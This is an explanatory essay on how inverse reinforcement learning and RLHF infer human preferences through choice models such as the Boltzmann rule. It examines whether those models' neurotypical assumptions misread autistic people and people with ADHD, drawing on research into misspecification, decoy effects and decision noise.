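# Neurotypical assumptions in preference learning, reward models and theory-of-mind tests

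## How machines infer what people want, and where a model of mind comes in

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, movements and ratings. This evidence is never enough by itself, because different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a guest leaves a party after forty minutes without a word to anyone. She may dislike the host, she may like the host but find the noise unbearable, or she may have enjoyed herself, used up her energy for company and gone home content. An observer deciding whether to invite her again has to choose among these explanations, and the choice depends on what the observer already believes about how what people want affects their behaviour.

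Designers have to build the same kind of belief into a machine that learns preferences. Those beliefs may suit some people better than others, particularly people without autism or ADHD. Alignment researchers and autism researchers have each studied part of this question, mostly without reading each other's work.

### Why the inference needs a human model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the machine searches for behaviour that produces a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. From records of when a party guest arrives, whom she talks to and when she goes home, an IRL algorithm would estimate how much she values company, quiet and sleep.

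To infer wants from actions, the algorithm needs a human model, which is an account of how wants produce actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the models in common use: people act perfectly on their wants; they choose better options more often, with some error; or they pursue reward while otherwise keeping their behaviour as varied as they can. Real people are far more complicated than any of these, so all of the models are misspecified, meaning that the assumed link between wants and actions differs from the true one. How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong reward function if it reproduces the driving, but one trying to learn what the driver wants cannot.

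More data will not remove the need for a model of how people act on what they want. Suppose two guests leave every party after forty minutes. One loves quiet and reliably gets it, while the other loves parties but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a general preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second explanation, so ruling it out requires an assumption about people.

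The idea is older than machine learning. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences". If someone regularly takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they infer that she prefers apples. They support this approach with theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, which show that any preferences obeying certain consistency rules can be represented on a single numerical scale, called a utility function. Skalse and Abate describe IRL as roughly the same project, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the influence of the economic work on IRL in detail. IRL adds sequences of actions over time and some tolerance for mistakes. It also inherits the theorems' main weakness, which is that they apply to people whose preferences obey the rules but can't establish whether a given person's do.

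Chatbots learn preferences in a related way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. Developers first pay many labellers to pick the better answer from each pair, and use the pooled choices to train a reward model that can score any piece of text. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

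The model of the human is easy to overlook here because nobody in this process watches a person act over time. It consists of the assumptions used to infer preferences from labellers' picks. Training treats each pick as a noisy sign that the labeller valued that answer more, and it treats all labellers as if they used the same scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives an example of what this leaves out: a labeller's preferences can shift over a long run of examples, while the method treats each judgement as independent of the last. At best, Lambert writes, the result reduces preferences that vary along many dimensions to one number.

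### Neurotypes and the double empathy problem

A neurotype is a broad kind of cognitive make-up, such as autistic, ADHD or neurotypical. The groupings are loose, and people within one differ widely. Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, have a make-up that differs from the majority's. Neurotypical people have none of these conditions. Many experiments compare autistic people with people who are not autistic. "Non-autistic" describes that comparison group more accurately than "neurotypical", since some of its members may well have ADHD.

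Clinicians diagnose autism from lasting difficulties with social give-and-take, nonverbal communication and relationships, together with repetitive patterns of behaviour. These traits vary widely. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reviews two long-running studies in which 35 and 46 per cent of adults diagnosed in childhood spoke few words or none. Most experiments on conversation leave these people out, so findings about "autistic adults" usually come from fluent speakers.

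Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) affects between 2 and 4 per cent of adults. According to research summarised in *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), adults with ADHD tend to lose attention faster over a long task and to use more words to tell the same story.

Some neurodivergent people hide their traits to be accepted, which is known as masking or camouflaging. A guest who masks might stay at a party until midnight, smile throughout and spend the next day recovering. An observer would conclude that she loves parties. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* also cites studies that associate masking with anxiety, depression and suicidality.

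Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to other people. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm does a small, mechanical part of this. Psychologists long explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, disputed that explanation. He argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure lies in the interaction and both experience it, which he called the double empathy problem. He described non-autistic people's guesses about autistic minds as "often wildly inaccurate". He also argued that autistic people have to learn how the majority thinks in order to get by, while most non-autistic people have no such need to understand autistic people. His article is a short conceptual argument with no experiment.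 Experiments came later, and researchers still disagree about how far they support it.

Milton was writing about people, but if his thesis holds for them, a machine that misreads an autistic guest may have the wrong model of humans. Someone with the right model may find her behaviour easy to understand.

### Four places where an assumption can sit

The choice rule links how much a person wants something to how reliably she acts on it. Most systems use some form of the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. Suppose the guest meant to leave at ten but became absorbed in a conversation and went home at one. Under this rule, the three extra hours count as evidence that she wanted to stay that long. If she regularly loses track of time, she will tend to stay later than she intends, and a system that treats all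 error as random will wrongly infer that she prefers to stay late.

A learning method also starts with a prior, which is a guess about what people tend to like, made before it has any data on the person at hand. If the prior allows for a love of company and a dislike of the host but gives no weight to pain from noise, the method will never infer that noise is the reason, however much it observes the person.

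Adjusting the guess for autistic people creates other problems. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) tested language models on everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. With the statement, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise turning down a social invitation. Some autistic users will want that advice, but others will want to go. Assuming that autistic people like solitude also overlooks the possibility that the guest who left early wanted company but the other guests were unkind. *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone* cites evidence that non-autistic people tend to see autistic peers as more awkward and less likeable, and that these impressions can lead to exclusion.

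Before a system can infer what people want, someone has to turn the scene into data, which involves interpreting cues. In the note "Avoided eye contact, seemed bored," the second half is an interpretation, though it reads like an observation. Such interpretations can be wrong when applied to a different group. De Marchena and colleagues report that in pairs of non-autistic people, more mutual gaze and more backchannels, the small noises listeners make to show they are following, went with better rapport. In autistic pairs, *less* of both predicted better rapport. A system that scored eye contact as a sign of liking would therefore tend to give lower scores to autistic pairs with better rapport.

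Niederlohmann (2026), in *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care*, describes the same habit among clinicians, who may take brief answers or a lowered gaze as resistance to treatment. The gaze might equally reflect concentration, sensory overload or depression. Niederlohmann advises recording the behaviour separately from its interpretation. This would help a machine as much as a therapist, because an algorithm that receives only the word "bored" cannot work out what the guest did.

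The last place a model of mind comes in is the pooling of labels. Suppose ten labellers read a description of the party. Nine judge the exit rude, and one, who has often left parties for the same reason, judges it sensible. A reward model with a single score will learn that such exits are mostly rude. The tenth labeller may be the only one who understood the guest, but her judgement remains only as a slight disagreement, which the training method can't distinguish from carelessness.

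Different combinations of these assumptions can explain the same choices, which makes errors hard to trace. If the prior doesn't include a preference for quiet, a guest who stays late at quiet parties and leaves loud ones early will look inconsistent. A method that estimates how reliably people follow their preferences will then rate her as erratic, even though she consistently chooses quiet.

### Derived from neurotypical people, or a better fit for them

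Calling one of these assumptions neurotypical can mean that designers took it from studies of neurotypical people or from labels that neurotypical people supplied. It can also mean that the assumption predicts neurotypical people better than others. Either claim can be true without the other, so establishing the second requires comparing the assumption's errors across groups.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the usual justifications for the Boltzmann rule, which are mathematical. The rule satisfies an axiom by the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on the other options available. It also makes the fewest assumptions of any rule that matches certain facts about the observed behaviour. These justifications do not rely on data from neurotypical people, but the rule might still fit neurotypical people better than it fits others.

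The Boltzmann rule does not fit anyone especially well. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people in general respond to how a question is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Neither habit is random error. So an experiment in which autistic people depart from the rule shows very little until non-autistic people have done the same task. The gap between the groups could be large, negligible, or in the unexpected direction.

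Assumptions based on non-autistic people can also hold fairly well for autistic people. Gestures help listeners follow speech that is hard to hear, and de Marchena and colleagues report that autistic adults benefit from them much as non-autistic adults do. A designer who had studied only non-autistic listeners would therefore have been right to assume that gestures help autistic adults too.

Pooled preference labels probably come mostly from neurotypical people, because most people are neurotypical and developers who recruit labellers without regard to neurotype will mostly recruit from that majority. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, write that preference data over-represents neurotypical viewpoints. However, one of the works they cite in support is a general paper on training with diverse preferences,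 not a count of labellers by neurotype. Even an exact count would not show whether the resulting reward model serves neurodivergent users worse.

### How much research joins the two fields

Very little work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) considers neurotype. As of December 2026, preprint searches pairing IRL with autism or neurodiversity return general papers on misspecification, including Skalse and Abate's, but nothing on neurotype. There is similarly little in pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI that serves people with differing values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), in discussing whose opinions RLHF favours, names political leaning, income, education, age and religion, but not neurotype.

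*Reframing misaligned AGI's*, a 2018 post on a forum for alignment researchers, made an early link between the fields by comparing a misaligned AI to a well-meaning assistant who is "extremely non-neurotypical", has no innate sense of empathy and takes instructions literally. The comparison treats the user's mind as normal and the machine's as odd, and it relies on the same deficit view that Milton had disputed in 2012.

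Mockaitytė's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology is the closest direct match to this topic. Mockaitytė considers whether each stage of RLHF would preserve the ways adults with ADHD communicate. One risk the thesis describes is that a labeller who must choose between two answers cannot reject both. Another is that if most labellers like concise answers, training may drive out the wordier style that many people with ADHD use. The thesis is a literature review with no experiment, and Mockaitytė describes its conclusions as interpretive. Clinicians' misreadings could also pass through medical records into AI training labels, though Niederlohmann calls this a hypothesis that needs testing.

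Researchers have measured more in finished chatbots. Rizvi and colleagues had language models rewrite Reddit sentences in an autistic or a neurotypical voice, and found that the autistic versions strayed slightly further from the original wording. They attributed the difference to training on majority preferences. That cause is an inference, because the models they compared differ in size, design and training data as well as in how their makers aligned them. Isolating the effect of preference training would require running the same test on one model before and after that training.

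## The choice rule that turns behaviour into preferences

When inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the Boltzmann rule, a mistake in the rule, or in the inputs designers give it, leads to a mistake about the person's preferences. Some of these mistakes are nearly harmless, while others reverse the inferred preference.

### From acts to an inferred reward

Suppose a guest can go to a party or stay at home. Let Q(a) stand for the value to her of option a, counting both what it brings straight away and what she expects to follow from it. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability that she takes that option:

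P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The algorithm gets probabilities by calculating the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total. β is her choice consistency. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β rises she gets closer to always taking the better option.

With only two options, the rule reduces to one line:

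ln(P(go) / P(stay)) = β × (Q(go) − Q(stay))

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that she goes. An observer who has counted her evenings out can calculate it, assume a value for β and solve for the gap in value. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey connecting IRL with economists' models of choice, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that this step yields only gaps in value. A guest who loves both kinds of evening and a guest who dreads both will behave alike if the gap in value is the same.

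Real problems involve many options and long sequences of choices. For these, the algorithm usually tries candidate reward functions, predicts how a person with each one would behave under the rule, and keeps the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

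Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula separately but interpret its randomness differently. In the machine-learning version, the person acts partly at random. In the economists' version, she always takes the best option, but her choices look random to an observer who doesn't know everything she knows. A low β then means she has strong reasons the observer can't see. The formula requires those hidden reasons to be unrelated from one occasion to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say researchers make it to keep the computation manageable. Sensitivity to noise would violate it, because the same hidden reason would affect her choices at every loud party.

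### A person who is less consistent than the observer assumes

Suppose two guests each value going to a party 2 units more than staying at home. The first has β = 1, so her odds of going are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and she goes 88 per cent of the time. The second has β = 0.5, so her odds are e, or about 2.7 to 1, and she goes 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for everyone takes the natural logarithm of the second guest's odds, gets 1, and wrongly concludes that she cares half as much about going as the first.

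*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, an observer who assumes the wrong consistency recovers the true reward function multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β, which here gives 2 × 0.5 / 1 = 1. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the observer still gets the order of the guest's preferences right.

The shrinkage does matter once a system weighs one person against another. Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant for two. One diner, with β = 0.5, prefers the quiet place by 2 units. The other, with β = 1, prefers the lively place by 1.5. Together, their preferences favour the quiet place. But the assistant assumes β = 1 for both, so it infers a preference of only 1 unit for the first diner and books the lively place. If people of some neurotype choose less consistently, which only experiments can establish,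 a system that adds up preferences this way will give theirs too little weight.

A single β also fails to describe someone whose consistency depends on her surroundings. A woman might have β = 1 in a quiet café and β = 0.25 in a loud bar. In the café she prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit and orders it 73 per cent of the time. In the bar she prefers a seat by the door to one by the speakers by 3 units, but picks it only 68 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 in both places infers a gap of 1 unit for the drink and 0.75 for the seat, and so wrongly concludes that she cares more about the drink.

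Perfect consistency causes a different problem because it hides how strong a preference is. If a guest always leaves at nine, we can infer that she prefers leaving to staying, but not by how much, since any strong preference would produce the same record. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* therefore excludes perfectly consistent people from its guarantees.

### A cost the observer leaves out

Another guest dislikes parties. Going is worth −2 to her, but declining is worth −3 because her friends would disapprove. Going is better by 1 unit, so at β = 1 she goes 73 per cent of the time. The observer does not know about the disapproval and treats an evening at home as worth 0. From the same 73 per cent, the observer infers that a party is worth +1 to her and concludes that she likes parties.

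Watching her at more parties of this kind would not expose the mistake, because the wrong reward function predicts her attendance perfectly. Analysts often get from gaps to rewards by fixing the value of one "anchor" option in each situation, as the observer did with the evening at home. Rawat and Rust point out that if the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour exactly. Predictions may then fail when circumstances change. Suppose the guest receives an invitation that none of her friends know about, so declining has no penalty. She will accept about 12 per cent of the time, but the observer will still expect 73 per cent.

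Masking could produce this pattern if a person joins in mainly to avoid disapproval, though we would need studies of masking to know how often it does. The guest herself is not making an error, since going is usually the right choice given the harm disapproval would do her.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study records that lack information the decision-maker had. In healthcare, for example, a decision that was sensible given what the clinician knew can look poor to someone reading the file. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Their method would probably not help the party-goer, because her attendance already looks optimal for someone who likes parties.

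Limited attention can also be mistaken for a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares methods on simulated drivers who may not notice every cone, parked car or patch of ice. Standard IRL assumes unlimited attention, so the comparison adds an unknown reward for crossing the ice to let it explain the driving. According to the paper, some sensible-looking reward function may always fit such behaviour well enough. A driver who overlooked the ice could then appear to have wanted to drive on it.

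### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from the way a person decides

So far the observer has assumed the Boltzmann rule and got some detail wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who sees only a person's acts and doesn't know the choice rule at all. They describe the person as a reward function together with a "planner", whatever process turns her wants into acts, including its biases and limits.

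Even if an observer knows exactly what a guest would do in every situation, that behaviour doesn't on its own show what she wants. Say she goes to the party, talks to two people and leaves at nine. She might want nothing and be following a fixed routine, she might want each thing she does at the moment she does it, or she might hate all of it and always pick the worst option. Each explanation fits perfectly, and *any* reward function will fit if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. Without further assumptions, an assistant that acts on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the maximum possible.

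Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and the strange explanations score very well on this measure. "She wants whatever she does" requires little beyond the record of her behaviour. The explanation that she always acts against her own wants is about as short as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner.

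They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify where a person errs and by how much. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include many facts like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture that they support but do not prove.

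Watching the person in more settings helps only if the observer already trusts some choice rule. When the invitation is secret, the guest's attendance falls from 73 to 12 per cent. An observer who trusts the Boltzmann rule can infer that the utility gap between going and not going has moved from +1 to −2, so she dislikes her friends' disapproval by 3 units. An observer who doesn't trust the rule could conclude from the same figures that she loves parties, loves disapproval even more, and tends to choose whatever she likes less.

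People often understand one another, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions "normative assumptions", meaning shared beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They caution against relying too heavily on one such assumption, that results reveal intentions, because someone who misses a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

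Normative assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. They do not discuss neurotype, but if autistic and non-autistic people also differ in their normative assumptions, as Milton's double empathy thesis would suggest, a designer's assumptions will fit some users better than others.

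### How much error the method tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) used two standards to determine which errors designers can tolerate in a human model. The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank all possible plans of action in the same order as the true one. For the Boltzmann rule, the only acceptable error under this standard is a wrong β. The looser standard requires agreement only about which plans are best. It allows many more errors, provided that in every situation the person takes her best option more often than any other.

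Under the looser standard, the observer will still identify a person's best options if she usually takes them, even if she is much more erratic than the rule predicts or makes her mistakes in an unusual pattern. The guarantee fails when she usually doesn't take them, as with the guest who means to leave at ten but usually stays until one. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes perfect choice, by contrast, tolerates no error at all.

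The example of the guest who feared disapproval shows the limits of the looser standard. The observer is right that going is her best plan, as long as the threat of disapproval remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the standard models can guarantee that an inferred reward function will carry over to a setting where actions have different consequences, even if the differences are slight and the model of the human is correct.

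The method also needs a discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct answer. In 2023 they had expected that it would give one.

Suppose that entering a room pays 900 units and leaving it one step later costs 1,000. For someone who values the next step's rewards at 0.9 of their present worth, these payments cancel out. They don't affect what she does, so her behaviour can't show whether her reward function includes them. An observer who assumes 0.91 instead calculates a loss of 10 units, enough to outweigh a real preference worth 2. Larger payments would leave a larger remainder, so any error in the discount rate, however small, can hide a real preference.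 Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the world responds to a person's actions, and note that estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal.

These are worst cases across all possible reward functions. Designers may get better guarantees by ruling out bizarre ones in advance. Skalse and Abate accept this, but warn that the person's true reward function has to be among those that remain.

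Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they too start with a bad case. They show that when options vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She follows the Boltzmann rule unless her preferences take one extreme form, which makes her a billion times as likely to pick a number within a tiny window around the one the observer recorded. The window can be so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes, but the recorded choice is strong evidence of the extreme preference, and the observer misses it.

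A real person's quirks are unlikely to line up with the observer's records like this. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases, and they find one under which

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch in behaviour.

The mismatch measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones, given the person's true wants. The condition is called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that making an option more rewarding never turns a person against it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate won't make her switch. Hong and colleagues concede that simple exceptions exist and give one involving navigation.

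A small mismatch therefore guarantees a small error when the condition holds, but the mismatch is large for the guest who feared disapproval. Given that a party is worth −2 to her, the observer's model predicts that she will go 12 per cent of the time, but she goes 73 per cent of the time. The bound therefore allows the observer to be badly wrong about her.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes and in a game called Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from how the pilot flew. The pilots were ten people from the researchers' own community, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the observer's model shifted from a near-perfect pilot towards the human one. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had merged all ten people into a single imitation pilot,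 so the test can't show whether the method would misread someone who flew differently from the rest.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward leaves all preferences in the same order but can produce a large measured error. A reward function with tiny values and its negative rank everything in reverse order, but the measured distance between them is small. Skalse and Abate add that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that only one does. Hong and colleagues' hopeful result seems a reasonable guide when there is a single unknown, such as the position of a landing pad. It is a much weaker guide to the open-ended wants of someone whose mind the designers don't understand well.

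### What a well-modelled bias reveals

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. They call a person irrational if her decisions bring less expected reward than the best possible ones. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small, randomly generated problems. Seven of the eight could make preferences easier to infer, given enough data and a correct model of the bias.

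Their driving simulation shows how. A driver is behind a slower car. If she plans far ahead, she merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed, so her driving reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot, so her mistake reveals her preference. An observer trying to tell four possible reward functions apart remained almost exactly as uncertain after watching the far-sighted driver. From the most short-sighted driver, the observer gained about half the information needed for certainty.

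The advantage depends on knowing what the bias is. Suppose a person walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. In many of their tests, though, the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even when it got the bias's strength wrong.

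If an observer knows that a guest loses track of time in absorbing conversations, the observer can learn which people and subjects she finds absorbing from the occasions when she stays late. Her behaviour may reveal more about her interests than that of a guest who always leaves on time.

All of this comes from simulation because researchers across the field have no independent way to check an inference about a real person. They would need to know her true reward function, which they could only get from her behaviour or her own reports, and those need interpreting too. They would also need a way to find the right model of her bias. Some researchers try to learn the link between behaviour and wants from examples instead of assuming it, as in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025).

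### Options the person cannot use

The Boltzmann rule compares the option a person took with the others they could have taken, so someone has to decide which options to include. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one that holds more. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

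An option can also be visible but unusable. Suppose a guest's friends are in the main room, where the music is too loud for her to stay. A few strangers are talking in the kitchen, and the garden is empty. She would love to be with her friends, but she can only choose between the kitchen and the garden. She picks the kitchen because some company is better than none. The observer counts the main room and the kitchen as her options and overlooks the garden. To the observer, she has turned down her friends for a room with less company, which suggests that she avoids company.

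Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each on small grid maps. They measured how much reward a robot lost by acting on its inference, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. When the person's best option was open to her and on the robot's list, the average loss was close to zero. When the robot's list contained all her real options plus a better one she could not use, the average loss was 0.23.

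The guest at the party belongs to the worst class, where the average loss was 2.06. In this class, the best option is on the robot's list but the person can't use it, and the list leaves out something she can do. Her choice may then be the worst item on the robot's list, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. The typical loss was zero even in this class, so a few very large losses, of up to 24.7, account for the high average. Freedman and colleagues drew the lists of options mostly at random, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen to real people.

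Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards listing too many options. That would help this guest somewhat, because with the garden on the list, her choice of the kitchen would count as evidence that she likes company. But she would still apparently have rejected the main room, so the observer would still underrate how much she likes her friends. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its list with the person. Here, it would ask her whether she could have stayed in the main room.

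## Whether autistic people and people with ADHD fit the choice rule

Experiments can check the Boltzmann rule's predictions. Experiments on ADHD partly support the idea that neurotypical people behave as the rule predicts and neurodivergent people don't, but the best-known experiment on autism contradicts it.

### ADHD and choices that follow value less closely

Psychologists estimate choice consistency, β, by asking people to choose repeatedly between options that pay off with different probabilities. A computer model tracks what each person could have learned so far, and the researchers find the β that makes the recorded choices most probable. Many papers instead report a "decision temperature", which is the inverse of β, so a high temperature means noisy choices.

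*Computational Psychiatry of ADHD* (Hauser, Fiore and colleagues, 2016) describes an early study of this kind, which found a raised decision temperature in adolescents with ADHD. Poor learning did not explain their behaviour well. They seemed to know which option was better but to act on that knowledge less reliably. Hauser and colleagues propose that the same unreliability explains why, in simple attention tests, people with ADHD miss more of the signals they should respond to, respond to more of those they should ignore, and vary more in speed. When Hauser and colleagues simulated such a test, lowering β was enough to make the results more like those of people with ADHD.

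The difference may depend on how many steps separate a choice from its reward. In *Exploring the steps of learning* (Katabi and Shahar, 2024), 28 students with ADHD and 26 without searched for a cartoon puppy. On each turn they picked one of two houses, then one of two doors, then one of two chests. The chance of finding the puppy behind each chest drifted over time, so they had to keep learning. When the gap between the two houses' chances of leading to the puppy widened by 50 percentage points, the students without ADHD chose correctly 22.6 per cent more often, while those with ADHD improved by 1.8 per cent.

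This disadvantage disappeared at the doors and chests. By one measure, the students with ADHD followed value more closely than the others at the second step. A single β would therefore describe them badly, since a low β would be wrong about their later choices and an ordinary β about their first.

Katabi and Shahar had a small sample, and they warn that small samples tend to exaggerate effects in ADHD research. Twenty of the 28 students with ADHD also took stimulant medication, which the researchers asked them to stop for at least a day. These students' β in the laboratory may therefore differ from their β when they make most of their decisions.

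### Noise or exploration

Someone who passes over the best-looking option may be checking whether another has improved. Hauser and colleagues give the example of foraging among fruit trees, where it helps to try a different tree now and then because the amount of fruit on each one changes. They cite simulations in which groups foraged best when 5 per cent of their members behaved as if they had ADHD.

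Katabi and Shahar cite several studies that favour this reading. In one, adults with ADHD made more exploratory choices among six options than other adults, and earned fewer points on all three days of the study. But the study counted any choice other than the option with the highest expected reward as exploratory, and a distracted person would make such choices too.

Better tests could distinguish exploration from distraction. An explorer should favour options she knows little about and stop exploring when she has no choices left in which to use what she learns. A distracted person's lapses should show neither pattern. The attention tests already suggest that exploration isn't the whole explanation, because a person learns nothing by missing a signal. Exploration also doesn't readily explain why Katabi and Shahar found a deficit only at the first step, even though trying a different door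 or chest would also have been informative.

In the Boltzmann rule, the value of an option includes whatever the person expects to gain from it later. Someone who tries a new restaurant to find out what it is like may therefore be following the rule. An observer who infers her preferences but ignores the value of finding out will underestimate how much she likes her usual restaurant.

### Decoys and autistic consistency

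Suppose a shopper is choosing between two USB drives. Drive A lasts longer and drive B holds more. The shop adds a third drive that is slightly worse than A in both respects. Hardly anyone buys this "decoy", but it makes people more likely to choose A. A decoy slightly worse than B has the opposite effect. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It violates Luce's axiom, and so the Boltzmann rule, because under the axiom the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on a third drive.

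In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017) showed ten pairs of products to 90 autistic adults and 212 other adults. Each pair appeared twice, once with a decoy favouring one product and once with a decoy favouring the other. The autistic adults more often picked the same product both times, by a moderate margin of 0.6 standard deviations. Decoys still influenced them, but they made fewer of the reversals that decoys are supposed to cause, by a smaller margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

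Farmer and colleagues tested several other explanations. Decoys had less effect on autistic adults even when they saw a pair for the first time, which counts against the idea that they were remembering earlier answers. Autistic adults also took longer over each choice, about 24 seconds against 18, but the difference in consistency remained after the researchers adjusted for this. It also remained after they adjusted for careless answers, measured by how often a person chose the decoy.

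The comparison group is a weakness of the study. The autistic adults came from a university research database and averaged 10.8 out of 16 on a test of reasoning. The comparison group came from a market-research panel and averaged 7.3. Farmer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, which is less convincing than comparing people of similar ability. They also excluded 41 panel members for failing attention checks, compared with three autistic adults, so the panel may have taken the task less seriously.

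In a second study, the researchers compared people from the general population who had many autistic traits with people who had few. Those with many traits were again more consistent, but the difference was smaller. It was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers left out everyone who reported an autism diagnosis or preferred not to say.

### The dispute over "enhanced rationality"

Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021) called findings like these "enhanced rationality" in their review *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*. They argued that autistic people rely less on mental shortcuts and are therefore less prone to bias. Part of their evidence came from earlier studies that had found a weaker framing effect in autistic people. The framing effect is the tendency to choose differently when the same gamble is described as a gain or a loss.

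One popular explanation is that autistic people deliberate more and trust their intuitions less. Psychologists usually test this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. For example, if five machines need five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Most people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. Some early studies found that autistic people gave more correct answers than non-autistic people, but did not match the two groups for general ability.

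Better-matched studies have not found this advantage. *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (Taylor, Farmer and colleagues, 2022) reports four large studies by a team that included the lead author of the decoy study. The most direct compared 200 autistic adults with 200 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and ability. The autistic adults described themselves as less intuitive, but the groups did not differ in how often they gave the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

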